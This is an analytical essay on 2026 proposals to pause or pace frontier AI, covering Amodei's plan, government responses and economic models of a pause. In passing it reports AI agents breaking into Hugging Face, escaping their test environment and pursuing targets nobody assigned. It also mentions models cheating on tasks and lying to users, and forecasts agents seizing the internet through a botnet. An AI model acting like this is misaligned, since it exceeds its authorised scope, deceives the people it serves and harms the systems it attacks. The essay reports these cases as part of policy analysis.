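The employees' main reason was that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that it is hard to predict how much this would speed up progress. The 2023 signatories had feared competition between companies. The new concern was a second source of speed, recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly improves its own code, design and training and builds its successors without human involvement. Each better model would help produce the next one sooner, leaving people less time to study any of them.

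Amodei wrote in September that this process was starting across the industry, including at Anthropic. As head of the company, he can see the work firsthand, but he also has a product to sell, so his account needs independent confirmation.

Even if he is right, progress would not necessarily accelerate out of control at once. AI could do much of the research while people still had to judge whether the results were any good. AI would then speed up research until human checking became the bottleneck. In a passage quoted by Tech Trenches, Amodei accepts that AI cannot yet build its own successor but thinks that it "may be capable of it in the near future".

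### Amodei's three steps

In September, Amodei made a longer case for pacing and gave two reasons. AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation, and agents in the attack on Hugging Face had pursued targets that nobody had given them. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable but no better aligned group of agents could take over the internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The attack is good evidence that current agents can act outside their assigned task, but the botnet forecast is his own judgement.

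He also thought a pause in 2023 had made little sense because the models of that time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree. He compared using them to learn about the dangers to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models, he wrote, are an "almost endless gold mine" of insight, and even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. This is a reasonable account of how a pause would be used, at least for technical research. But the 2023 signatories also wanted time for governments to create regulators and auditors, and that work didn't depend on how capable the models were. The argument could also justify putting off a pause indefinitely, since next year's models will always be more instructive than this year's.

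Amodei's plan begins with embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside a company with access similar to that of its employees. They would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trains them. Regulators sometimes place supervisors inside banks in a similar way. Anthropic committed itself to this step alone. In the second step, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some forms of this agreement would need government help to be legal. In the third step, democratic governments would seek agreement with authoritarian ones. Amodei insists that China must not overtake the United States in the meantime, and he supports export controls on advanced chips and measures against model theft, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s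 3 steps to pace AI development*.

Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace frontier development and said that OpenAI would admit embedded evaluators too. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", but added that research itself was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding capabilities would do little about Amodei's first concern, because a company can use an unreleased model to build the next one. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that neither Altman nor Musk endorsed the full plan. Critics suspected that the proposal was marketing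 ahead of Anthropic's stock market listing, and both Trump and Chinese state media rejected it.

| | PauseAI | Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | Employees' letter, July 2026 | Amodei, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What stops or slows | Training above GPT-4 without guaranteed safety | Development of superintelligence | Nothing yet | The rate at which models improve |
| Who must act | All UN members | Not stated | The US government, as part of an international effort | Anthropic, then companies in democracies, then other countries |
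| For how long | Until safety is guaranteed | Until both conditions are met | Left for later | No fixed period; "an extra year or two" would help |
| Who enforces it | An international agency | Not stated | Tools still to be built | Evaluators check; governments support |
| What allows a restart | A guarantee of safety, subject to a veto | Scientific consensus and public support | Left for later | Nothing stops, so no condition |

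### How slow is slower?

In September, Amodei called for AI to be developed at a "balanced rate", but people could agree to that while imagining quite different speeds. After his second essay, on 30 November, thezvi was still asking what it means to pace the frontier and what concrete steps it requires. Unless the speed is specified, nobody can tell whether a promise to slow down has been broken.

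In the second essay, Amodei proposed five principles for a law, including a waiting period of about 60 to 90 days before a company may use a much more capable model to improve the next generation. The responsible authority could extend the wait, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). Anthropic is already trying a 14-day version. Even if training took no time, a company using each model to improve the next could build only about four generations a year with a 90-day wait, or about six with a 60-day wait.

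The waiting period limits how often AI can contribute to its successor, but not how large each improvement can be. A company could also keep using its previous model for research during the wait, or release many small upgrades and argue that none was large enough to count. Another of the five principles, the power to block a model whose safety lags behind its capabilities, would address some of these problems. Companies would also have to assess risks before training a new frontier model or using it internally, which would cover work that the public never sees. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) explains that Amodei wants these rules in law because he doesn't think voluntary measures will bind everyone.

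Evaluators could check whether a company kept to a waiting period if they saw enough of its work. thezvi writes that the companies have given evaluators some access but not the full access of an employee, partly to protect trade secrets. An evaluator with partial access might confirm that a waiting period was scheduled but miss an experiment that violated it.

On the same day, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed a different measure in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They called for limits on how smart superintelligence may become relative to people, which society could relax as safety methods and human abilities improve. Developers would also have to show that their safeguards were sufficient before passing each capability threshold. At the first threshold, the test would be whether people can still monitor what the model is doing. According to People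 Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, Pachocki had called for shared measures of progress eight days earlier.

To set the thresholds, OpenAI suggests using perplexity alongside other tests, and it has decided to publish its own progress on this measure. Perplexity shows how well a model predicts text. For a text of N words, where pᵢ is the probability the model gave to each word that actually came next, it is exp(−(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ). A model that gives every correct word a probability of one in ten scores 10, and a perfect predictor scores 1. (In practice developers count fragments of words.)

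Perplexity is easy to calculate, but companies could compare their results only after agreeing on which text to use and how to divide words into fragments. It also mainly reflects pre-training, while much of the recent progress has come from post-training, which can make a model far better at carrying out tasks without improving its perplexity. OpenAI's plan to combine it with other evaluations is therefore essential. In the post reproduced by NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), Altman called the limit on superintelligence "a high-level idea" and said the details would matter a lot. Neither he nor Brockman said how much smarter than people an AI would have to be to exceed the limit.

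A better definition of pacing wouldn't satisfy those who want a ban. Casar replied to Amodei that "we must ban AI too powerful for humans to control", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). thezvi wants Amodei to answer the blogger Scott Alexander's question of whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if every relevant party joined. Such a pause would address Amodei's worry about authoritarian states, but not his other two reasons for continuing, which are the technology's benefits and his belief that people can build it safely.

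## Why French ministers rejected a pause, and how other governments answered

The 2023 letter and Amodei's 2026 plan both needed governments to bring in the companies that would not slow down voluntarily. French ministers rejected both. In April 2023 the digital minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, rejected a moratorium because he wanted France to master AI and then set rules for it. In September 2026 the finance minister, Roland Lescure, wanted France to catch up and added that the people now asking for a slowdown would gain from it.

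### What Barrot said in 2023

Barrot was responding both to the Future of Life Institute's letter and to Italy, where the privacy regulator had temporarily banned ChatGPT for breaking the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law. He told the newspaper La Tribune that a wave of "technophilia", in which ChatGPT would solve all the world's problems, had given way to "technophobia", in which people wanted a moratorium or even a ban. "Neither position is correct", he said, according to Techzine's *French Digital Minister*. He thought that ChatGPT broke EU privacy law, but he still opposed a ban like Italy's. That decision was not his to make. It belonged to France's data protection authority, the CNIL, which had already received at least two complaints.

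In an exchange published by the Assemblée nationale on 5 April as *Intelligence artificielle*, Barrot told deputies that AI was already saving lives by detecting cancers early and speeding up the search for vaccines, and that France should master it instead of submitting to it. The Socialist deputy Hervé Saulignac then revealed that ChatGPT had written his question. Speaking for himself, he called the pause "absolutely illusory" because the private groups doing the research had no interest in slowing down. He also thought the EU was legislating too slowly and wanted a regulator very soon. Barrot replied that Europe would be the first democracy with a legal framework for AI. The framework would forbid some uses, require audits and transparency for others, and leave the rest free.

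Barrot gave examples to a parliamentary committee on 9 May, in a hearing recorded in the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu Commission des affaires culturelles et de l’éducation* (2023). The planned AI Act would ban the use of AI for mass surveillance. In health or transport, where faulty software can kill people, companies would have to meet audit and transparency duties before selling a product. Video game makers could use AI as they liked. Barrot also objected to the Italian regulator's strict reading of the GDPR. Developers need very large data sets, and he called it senseless to interpret the law in a way that would forbid AI development in Europe. He preferred to change the rules and find technical solutions, so that Europeans could build these tools instead of borrowing them from other powers.

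By June he was describing this as an "ardent obligation". In a second Assemblée nationale exchange with deputies, also titled *Intelligence artificielle*, he said it was out of the question for AI to end up in the hands of powerful private interests on which Europe would depend. He also had a cultural reason. According to Wavestone's *Quelle politique nationale en matière de souveraineté numérique ?* (2023), a consultancy's summary of a talk he gave in April, he thought ChatGPT presents human knowledge through its designers' view of the world, and he wanted models that represented French language and culture.

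Put together, his argument is roughly this:

1. AI is neither good nor bad in itself. Its effects depend on how people use it.
2. A law that sorts uses by risk can prevent the harm while development continues.
3. A country has to master a technology before it can make it follow the country's principles.
4. Without models of its own, France would depend on foreign companies and their values.
5. France should therefore build models and regulate their use, without a ban or a moratorium.

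### How well the argument holds

Barrot's argument is stronger against a ban on ChatGPT than against the pause proposed in the letter. The Future of Life Institute wanted to stop only the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4. No French developer had a model that powerful, so French laboratories could have kept working while OpenAI waited. If dependence on American companies was the problem, Barrot had a reason to support the pause. He could have objected that six months was too short to catch up, or that a temporary stop might become permanent, but he made neither point in these statements.

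Cédric O, France's digital minister until 2022, also described the letter too broadly. In The Jordan Times in July 2023, he wrote that it called for a six-month moratorium on developing generative AI systems, which produce text or images (O, 2023). Such a moratorium would have stopped every French start-up in the field. O had a personal stake because he was a founding adviser to Mistral, a new Paris company that builds these systems, and owned shares in it.

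The premise that everything depends on use doesn't address the letter's main worry, which was that developers could lose control of a system. That might happen before anyone had sold it to a hospital or a games studio. A general-purpose model also has no single use by which to classify it. Barrot told the committee that the negotiators were dealing with the new questions ChatGPT raised, such as copyright, privacy and disinformation, but he did not mention loss of control. A deputy at the hearing quoted him as calling such systems an "approximate parrot", and someone who sees them that way has little reason to fear losing control of them. Amodei has since said something similar about the models of 2023, but a judgement about that year's AI is little guide to agents that can break into other companies' computers.

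Barrot cited the EU's rules for crypto-assets to show that regulation and innovation can go together. He said the rules created confidence, which drew American companies' interest to Europe after the crypto exchange FTX collapsed. This is decent evidence that clear rules can attract business. It is weaker evidence that they can prevent disasters, because nobody could recover from the accidents that worry supporters of a pause the way investors can recover from a failed exchange. Barrot also admitted that the AI Act would address only some of the questions that AI raises.

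Italy is a counterexample to the claim that mastery has to come first. It had no rival to ChatGPT, yet its regulator got OpenAI to change how it handled users' data. Barrot himself told the committee that this had partly solved the problem. The regulator could do this because OpenAI wanted Italian customers. But understanding what happens inside a model is harder than checking how a company stores data, and a country with its own developers may well be better placed to do it.

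Barrot's warning about dependence has held up best. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreigners' access to its most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on national security grounds. Anthropic found that it would have to check every user's nationality and switched both models off for all its customers, according to InfoCom's *Η ΕΕ ζητά κοινή γραμμή με τις ΗΠΑ* (2026). Barrot had worried about private companies, and here a government gave the order, but the result for European customers was the same. This is a good reason for Europe to have its own models, though it would be just as good if the best American models were improving half as fast.

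Barrot explicitly rejected a moratorium in a newspaper interview, while the parliamentary exchanges mostly show what he wanted instead. In June 2023 Ardouin, a deputy from the president's party, cited the call for a six-month moratorium in a written question to him, *Dérives potentielles de l'intelligence artificielle et de ChatGPT*, and asked what the government would do to protect internet users. The question lapsed a year later at the end of the parliamentary term, with no answer on record.

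### Lescure and the motives of the leaders

Lescure spoke to Reuters on 16 September 2026, four days after Amodei's essay, at an event held by the start-up lobby France Digitale. In the report carried by CNA, he said the calls to slow down were now coming from "those at the top of the class", and he could clearly see their interest in making everyone behind them slow down too. He wanted France and Europe to step up their efforts "to become a leader and to be able to manage the risks". Asked whether AI threatened humanity, he said he was wary of definitive statements because they can become a way to escape collective responsibility, but he did see risks in cybersecurity and education.

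He questioned the leaders' motives, arguing that they were asking everyone to slow down and that a general slowdown would keep them in the lead. He concluded that the request served the leaders and that Europe should do the opposite.

This objection did not apply in quite the same way to the 2023 letter, because most of its signatories worked outside the leading companies. In 2026, Amodei and Altman ran two of those companies. It is fair to look harder at a proposal when the people making it might profit from it, but they may still be right, so it makes sense to check the evidence. Some of that evidence doesn't depend on the word of anyone who wants a slowdown. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and OpenAI had nothing obvious to gain from admitting it.

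Whether a slowdown keeps the leaders in front depends on how it works. Suppose that a leading company scores 100 on some scale of ability, a follower scores 70, and both gain 10 points a month. The numbers are invented, but they show how much the design matters:

| Rule | Leader after three months | Follower after three months | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 130 | 100 | 30 |
| Nobody may go above 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
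| Everyone may gain at most 5 points a month | 115 | 85 | 30 |
| Only the leader has to keep to 5 points a month | 115 | 100 | 15 |

A pause on systems above the current frontier, like the one in the 2023 letter, would help the follower. Lescure's complaint fits a speed limit on everyone, which would keep the gap at 30 points and mean the follower needs six months instead of three to reach the leader's starting level.

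Amodei's proposals don't fit into any one row. The waiting period applies to companies with a much more capable new model, so it would mainly hold back the leaders. The limits he wants companies in democracies to agree on could become a general speed limit, depending on the details. Anthropic has also slowed itself down with its own short waiting period and a six-week delay, both mentioned in Nakanune.ru's *ЕС призвал заключить глобальное соглашение по ИИ* (2026). That counts a little against the idea that it only wants others to slow down, though six weeks is a small sacrifice.

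Expensive rules can also protect large companies. An outside audit may cost a start-up nearly as much as it costs OpenAI, which has far more revenue to pay for it. In June 2026 Arthur Mensch, Mistral's co-founder and head, accused his American competitors of a "marketing of fear" and said that they wanted regulation simply to stop others from catching up, according to franceinfo's *Solidifier des monopoles* (2026). He was talking about regulation in general, three months before Amodei's essay, so he was not replying to the call for a slowdown. He also has a commercial interest of his own, since Mistral is trying to catch up and would benefit from light rules. Lawmakers could meet much of the objection about cost by applying the expensive duties only to the most powerful models.

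Not all the American companies wanted to slow down either. On the day Lescure spoke, Lausson (2026), in *« Le marché et les tribunaux suffiront »*, reported that Meta's head, Mark Zuckerberg, firmly opposed a slowdown and thought competition and the fear of lawsuits were enough to keep AI in check. If Amodei's self-interest is a reason to doubt his proposal, Zuckerberg's is also a reason to doubt his refusal.

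Self-interest also counts against France's position. In December President Emmanuel Macron said that if Europe is to have a frontier model, it will be Mistral's, according to ABC Color's *Macron pide a líderes europeos "más fondos públicos" a la IA* (2026). Since both sides have interests, their motives can't settle much. The important question is how large the danger is, and on that Lescure offered little more than a distrust of people who sound certain.

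### Would catching up make AI safer?

Lescure also argued that Europe has to lead in AI to manage its risks. CNA paraphrases him as saying that France and Europe must speed up their use of AI, but in his own words he spoke of becoming a leader. These goals differ, because a French hospital could quickly adopt today's models even during a pause in training stronger ones. If Lescure mainly meant use, he had no need to reject such a pause.

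If he meant building AI, he still had to explain why those who are good at building it would also be good at controlling it. OpenAI was among the world's best AI developers in July 2026, when its agents escaped from their test environment. Racing to keep a lead may also leave a company less time to check its models.

A stronger version of his case is that engineers who have trained large models know where to look for problems, that a government can inspect a company at home more easily than one abroad, and that a country with a frontier model may count for more in international talks. These points are plausible, but they mostly show that governments need expertise and access. Governments could also get these by hiring evaluators and by making companies give them access to models before selling in Europe. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, made a similar proposal at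 the G7 summit in June. InfoCom reports that she compared AI to aircraft, which engineers test before they fly, and wanted independent bodies to assess models before they reach the market.

Europe is far behind. In a report of 30 November, the EU's AI envoy, Jim Hagemann Snabe, counted 59 advanced models from the United States, 35 from China and two from Europe, including Britain. According to Realtid's *Macron ryter ifrån mot företagsledare*, he gave Europe 12 to 18 months to narrow the gap. A count of models is a crude measure, because one company can release several similar models while another releases a single better one. But if the deadline is even roughly right, a slowdown at the frontier would help Europe by giving it longer to catch up. Lescure could have opposed limits that bind Europe's developers as tightly as America's while supporting a limit on the leaders, but he did not distinguish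 between the two.

A European model would give Europe more control over who may use it, but Europe would still depend on foreign chips to run it. Macron admitted in December that it is very difficult to advance without the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC and the American chip designer Nvidia, according to Alliancy's *Emmanuel Macron presse les entreprises d'adopter l'IA… sans cesser d'embaucher des juniors* (2026).

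### What other governments said in September

Germany had given a similar answer two days before Lescure. Heine (2026) reported for Reuters, in *L'Europe entre dans le débat sur la sécurité de l'IA*, that Berlin rejected a pause because it would mean falling behind. Britain and Spain joined the debate the same day, with Spain's minister criticising Donald Trump, but neither country announced a pause.

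Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, refused a pause, but he told Politico that he wanted an AI safety body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, according to Calea Europeană's *UE pledează pentru adoptarea unor norme globale privind inteligența artificială*. PauseAI wants an agency on the same model to approve training runs. The body Wildberger wanted could one day help to check that countries were keeping to a pause.

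The European Commission was the most open to slowing down. On 14 September it responded that AI companies must show that their systems are safe in order to operate in the EU, according to The Jerusalem Post's *EU demands proof of safety from AI firms*. This puts the burden of proof on the developer, but only for access to the European market. A company could keep training a stronger model in Texas and decide later whether to offer it in Europe.

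Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission vice-president responsible for technology, called for common global rules in response to a former Anthropic engineer's warning that AI could wipe out humanity. She said EU law already makes companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI assess and reduce the risk of losing control of a model, but other countries don't require this.

Von der Leyen went furthest. *IA : Ursula von der Leyen soutient à son tour le ralentissement* (Rahmoune, 2026) reported on 16 September that she supported a slowdown and wanted to bring the main laboratories together to discuss what should follow. Lescure dismissed the calls for a slowdown the same day, so Paris and Brussels did not share a position.

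In Washington the main concern was China. Trump rejected Amodei's plan, and Andrew Puzder, the US ambassador to the EU, said in Riga that the United States would not let others regulate American companies so heavily that they could no longer outpace China. Calea Europeană reports that he still wanted the EU to work with the United States on AI, within that limit. Chinese state media also rejected Amodei's plan. Their articles are a sign of what the leadership thinks, but weaker evidence than a minister's statement would be.

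Germany worried that a pause would leave it further behind, and the United States worried about losing its lead. Both fears make sense if other countries keep developing AI during the pause. If everyone stopped at the same level and stayed there, Germany would fall no further behind and China would not overtake the United States. Neither government's objection applies to a pause that everyone kept, and neither government said whether it would accept one.

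### The French position in December 2026

Amodei's second essay, at the end of November, raised the question again. Puel (2026), in *Dario Amodei appelle de nouveau à ralentir le développement de l’IA*, described it as an update of Amodei's doctrine. On 1 December the EU's digital ministers met in Brussels, and several asked for an international agreement on AI safety. Hungary had already proposed requiring frontier laboratories to admit independent evaluators, which would make Amodei's voluntary first step a legal duty.

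The French digital minister, Anne Le Hénanff, sounded quite different from Lescure. She said that Europe must play an important role in creating a framework for AI safety. She disagreed with the view, which some parts of the world might hold, that safety is their business and not Europe's, according to Newsbomb's *Politico για Anthropic*. She did not ask for a pause. UA.News' *EU ministers call for global AI safety pact* reports that Wildberger, at the same meeting, repeated that Europe needs to catch up in advanced models.

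Macron spent the rest of the week calling for speed. After a summit at the Élysée on 2 December, he said Europeans had no choice but to accelerate and could win the race. Eight large companies promised to work together on AI, and two of them, Mistral and the Dutch chip-machine maker ASML, plan to build computing capacity for advanced models. The French presidency, which is promoting the plan, estimated that the eight companies' projects could add as much as €150 billion a year to Europe's economy by 2030–2035, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race* (2026). France itself has announced a smaller sum. In June, Prime Minister Sébastien Lecornu promised an extra €655 million for AI (Boursorama, *Rentrée 2027*) in the name of "strategic autonomy".

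Yet Macron also called for more control over AI. In a post reproduced in Enikos' *Μακρόν και Γέτεν κινητοποιούν οκτώ βιομηχανικούς κολοσσούς* (2026), he wrote that people will not adopt AI widely without trust. He told Politico that Europe could not accept depending only on American and Chinese models, and that governments should lead in regulating AI. He wanted an international system in which independent experts test powerful models before release, and proposed discussing common safety standards with the United States and China, according to Kommersant's *Макрон*. AiF's *Макрон признал отставание ЕС в адаптации к развитию ИИ* adds that companies would have to report serious incidents and accept liability for them.

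Macron's plan goes further than Barrot's 2023 proposal. Barrot wanted audits for products in sensitive fields such as health, and believed that the danger lay in how people used AI. Macron wants tests for powerful models whatever their use, because he thinks these models affect every country's security. In the accounts of the interview, he did not say what would happen to a model that failed. If failure blocked its release, his plan would include a limited conditional pause.

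A test before release would also come late for some dangers. In the week of the Brussels meeting, Anthropic announced that unreleased Claude models had found theoretical weaknesses in ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two encryption standards meant to protect data against future quantum computers. The models found these weaknesses inside the company, before the kind of test Macron proposed would have happened.

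## What a pause would gain and cost in theory

Even a pause that everyone observed could do more harm than good. Suppose every developer in every country stopped on the same day and restarted together. The world would have more time with the AI it already has, and the benefits and harms of better AI would come a little later.

### What the extra time could buy

The main argument for a pause is that safety research needs more time than the race allows. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Yudkowsky's organisation, point out that training sets a model's weights automatically and that nobody can then adjust them by hand to give the model a particular goal. They also note that easier problems remain unsolved. Users can still word requests to get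 past a model's restrictions, and some models cheat on tasks and lie to users despite their developers' best efforts.

Suppose, for illustration, that a new generation of models appears every six months and researchers need nine months to understand how each one goes wrong. They fall three months further behind with every generation. A six-month pause would let them clear the backlog from two generations, but they would begin to fall behind again after the restart. The gain would last only if they used the time to develop faster methods, or if the pause ended with a rule that made developers wait for the researchers.

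The value of a pause also depends on whether institutions are ready when it ends. A regulator has to hire people who understand the models, decide what to test and get legal powers to demand the results. If it finishes this work during the pause, it can supervise every later model, but if it is still half built, the pause will mostly have delayed the same race.

Time also matters because faults may become harder to correct. Today a company can take a faulty model off its servers and retrain it. Withdrawing the model would be much harder once hospitals and banks depended on it, and perhaps impossible if it could copy itself elsewhere. Scher and colleagues expect the hardest problems to appear only in systems so capable that humanity could not recover from a failure.

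This is a strong reason not to build such systems early. But if the worst faults appear only in advanced systems, researchers who spend a pause studying weaker ones may never see those faults. The philosopher Bostrom (2026) develops this objection in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He expects moderate progress on safety until the critical systems exist, then a burst of progress once researchers can study those systems and use them in their work.

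The best reply is that researchers would keep every existing model during a pause in training. They would also have longer to study the newest one than they get in a race, when attention moves to its successor within months. They would lose access only to models not yet built, and how much that matters depends on whether faults carry over from one generation to the next. Amodei thinks researchers can already learn a great deal from today's models, which makes a pause more useful now than it would have been in 2023.

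### What delay would cost

About 170,000 people die every day, or about 31 million in six months. If AI would eventually prevent one death in ten, a figure chosen only for illustration, then getting that ability six months later would mean about three million more deaths. Supporters of a pause can't dismiss this as speculation, because their own case also rests on forecasts of what future AI will do.

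The calculation assumes that the pause delays the medicine by the full six months. Bostrom doubts that AI would cut death rates quickly, because new treatments need long clinical trials and then years to reach most patients. But a treatment discovered six months later will usually enter trials six months later too, so the delay would still do harm. Exemptions are a better answer, because many medical tools don't need a frontier model and a pause on the largest training runs could leave them alone. Scher and colleagues would preserve access to current AI applications, but they concede that their agreement would give up beneficial new capabilities and impose costs on industry and financial markets. Their halt might last decades, so these losses could be far larger than those from a six-month pause.

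The economic cost works in a similar way. Suppose better AI would raise annual growth from 2% to 10%. A six-month delay would then leave incomes about 4% lower at every later date, and people would reach each level of income about five months later. This loss would be modest for a country that is already rich but more serious for someone who cannot afford a doctor.

An average also leaves out differences in how a pause would affect people. A healthy 20-year-old can wait ten years for a safer version of a technology that might cure the diseases of old age, but an 85-year-old probably won't live that long. Bostrom argues that people who are old, ill or poor should generally want powerful AI sooner, since they have less to lose and less time to wait.

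He also warns that a short pause could become permanent. People tend to keep putting off things that frighten them, and even if a law sets an end date for the pause, parliament can extend it. A six-month pause therefore has some chance of lasting much longer.

### A break-even rule

A simple rule puts the gains and costs on one scale. Let T be the length of the pause in years, b the benefit that people forgo in each year of delay, and V the loss if a catastrophe happens. The pause costs Tb. If it lowers the probability of catastrophe by Δp, it saves ΔpV on average. It pays when

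Δp > Tb / V

Suppose b = 1, so one unit is a year of AI's benefits, and T = 0.5, for a six-month pause. If V, the loss from a catastrophe, is 1,000 units, the pause is worthwhile if it lowers the probability of catastrophe by more than 0.05 percentage points, or one chance in 2,000. If V is 20 units, the pause has to lower the probability by more than 2.5 points, or one chance in 40. These values of V are only illustrations. Two people who agreed on every fact about AI could still disagree about a pause because they chose different values of V.

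Somebody might set V at 1,000 because extinction would kill everyone alive and prevent all later generations. A person who expects AI to bring only modest benefits would also choose a high number, since V is measured in years of those benefits. A low V makes sense for somebody who gives little weight to people not yet born, or who thinks the likely catastrophe is a terrible accident from which the world would recover. It also makes sense for somebody who expects AI to cure most diseases, because each year of delay would then do so much harm.

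Much of the disagreement is about future generations. *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating* traces the special weight some people give to extinction back to Bostrom's much earlier paper "Astronomical Waste". The essay disputes that AI needs a different kind of analysis from housing or medicine.

The rule also requires an estimate of Δp, which nobody has measured. If safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, a six-month pause would remove about 5% of it. The pause would then be worthwhile if the initial risk was above about 1% with V = 1,000, or above about 49% with V = 20. Many people who worry about AI put the risk between these figures, so whether the rule favors a pause at their estimates depends on V.

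Long bans are harder to justify. A twenty-year ban has to lower the risk by two percentage points if V = 1,000 and by 100 points if V = 20, in which case it could never be justified. Someone can therefore support a six-month pause and oppose the superintelligence ban without contradiction.

### The overhang

A pause could also raise the risk, which would make Δp smaller or even negative. If developers can't train larger models but chips and training methods keep improving, unused potential, called an overhang, builds up. Developers could use it all at once when the pause ends. Bostrom lists this among the ways a pause could backfire. The advance afterwards might be explosive, and society would have missed the chance to adapt to weaker systems first. Some experts surveyed by Caviola and Saad (2025), in *Futures with Digital Minds*, had a related worry about a different moratorium, on building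 computers capable of subjective experience. They feared that people would create such systems later, when more was at stake.

The size of an overhang can be calculated from assumed growth rates. Suppose that each year chips become 2.5 times as powerful for the same money and better methods make each calculation three times as useful. Together these multiply what a developer can do by 2.5 × 3 = 7.5 a year. Growth compounds, so the factor for half a year is √7.5, or about 2.7. If idle researchers turned to improving methods and raised the yearly gain from methods from threefold to sixfold, the half-year factor would be √15, or about 3.9.

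These growth rates leave out any effect of the pause on work other than training. Companies that can't train larger models have less reason to buy the newest chips, which leaves chipmakers less money to develop better ones. Companies might also do less research on methods, because they couldn't test the results at full scale. In the table, which uses the same invented growth rates, "half speed" means that six months of pause bring only three months' worth of the usual improvement.

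| During a six-month pause | Gain from chips | Gain from methods | Stored factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and methods improve as usual | 1.6 | 1.7 | 2.7 |
| Methods improve six times a year | 1.6 | 2.4 | 3.9 |
| Both improve at half speed | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| Chips improve as usual, research on methods stops | 1.6 | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| Chips at half speed, research on methods stops | 1.3 | 1.0 | 1.3 |

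In most of these cases, AI ends up no more powerful than it would have been without a pause. If chips and methods improve at their usual speed, developers gain the same factor of 2.7, but all at once when the pause ends instead of gradually over the six months. If the pause also slows investment or research, the jump is smaller and AI stays somewhat behind where it would have been. AI ends up more powerful only if idle researchers speed up the work on methods, and then by a factor of about 1.4 (3.9 divided by 2.7).

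A sudden jump is still a reasonable concern, because it gives people less time to notice that something is going wrong. Regulators could make it more gradual by raising the limit on training compute in stages. Three increases of 40% would raise the limit by a factor of about 2.7, though chips and methods would keep improving in the meantime. Large training runs also take weeks or months, so developers couldn't use the whole overhang immediately. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* presents a model in which a quick catch-up can even lower total risk, but the model holds only if danger rises no faster than speed.

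The problem is much more serious for a long pause. At the same growth rates, the overhang after ten years would be a factor of about 560 million, or about 9,500 if all research on methods also stopped. These figures are not forecasts, since growth rarely continues unchanged for ten years, but they explain why proposals for a long halt restrict much more than training runs. Scher and colleagues would forbid training above 10²⁴ operations, require approval for runs above 10²², and restrict research on methods that could lead to superintelligence. Outside monitored sites, they would allow no more than the equivalent of 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025. These restrictions would shrink the overhang considerably, but governments would decide which computer science people may do, a much greater drawback than six months without a new model.

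### Jones's model of growth and extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the Stanford economist Jones (2023) asks how much extinction risk a society should accept in return for faster growth. In his simpler model, people's consumption grows by 10% each year they use advanced AI, and each year of use carries a fixed probability of ending humanity. After T years, consumption has multiplied by e^(gT), where g is the growth rate, and the probability that humanity has survived is e^(−δT), where δ is the yearly risk.

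Society should keep using the AI as long as g/δ, the growth rate divided by the yearly risk, is greater than the value of a year of life measured in years of consumption. Jones puts that value at about 6 for the United States, where a year of life is worth around $250,000 and the average person consumes around $40,000 a year. With 10% growth and a 1% yearly risk, g/δ is 10, so it makes sense to start. But as people get richer, an extra dollar matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so the value of a year of life rises. Society should stop using the AI when that value reaches 10.

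When that happens depends on γ, which measures how quickly the satisfaction from extra consumption declines. If γ = 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of satisfaction. People should then use the AI for 40 years, which would make them 55 times richer but carry a one-in-three chance of extinction. If γ = 2, satisfaction has an upper limit, and people should stop after four and a half years, when they would be 57% richer and have taken a 4% chance of extinction.

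With a yearly risk of 2%, g/δ falls to 5, which is below 6 from the start, so in the model people shouldn't use the AI at all. Doubling the risk thus cuts the time they should use it from 40 years to none, at least for γ = 1, and Jones calls his two values for the yearly risk "completely made up". The model is therefore not much use for deciding whether to pause, but it helps identify which disagreements matter.

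In his second model, society takes the risk once, when it adopts the AI. The AI can also halve the death rate, from 1% to 0.5% a year, which doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200. The table shows the highest chance of extinction that would be worth accepting.

| How fast people tire of money | Growth of 10% a year | Unlimited consumption at once | Growth of 10% and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
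| γ = 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| γ = 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| γ = 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

For anyone with γ of 2 or more, unlimited wealth justifies hardly more risk than fast growth does, while longer lives justify much more. This is because extra money is worth less to people as they get richer, whereas extra years of life keep their value in this model. The case against a pause is therefore much stronger when it is based on medicine rather than growth, and supporters of a pause have to answer the medical argument first.

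Caring more about future generations can lower or raise the risk worth accepting. When Jones gives the future more weight in the case of unlimited consumption, the acceptable risk at γ = 2 falls from 7.1% to 3.1% if AI doesn't lengthen lives. If AI does lengthen lives, the acceptable risk rises from about 30% to 91%, because later generations would live longer too.

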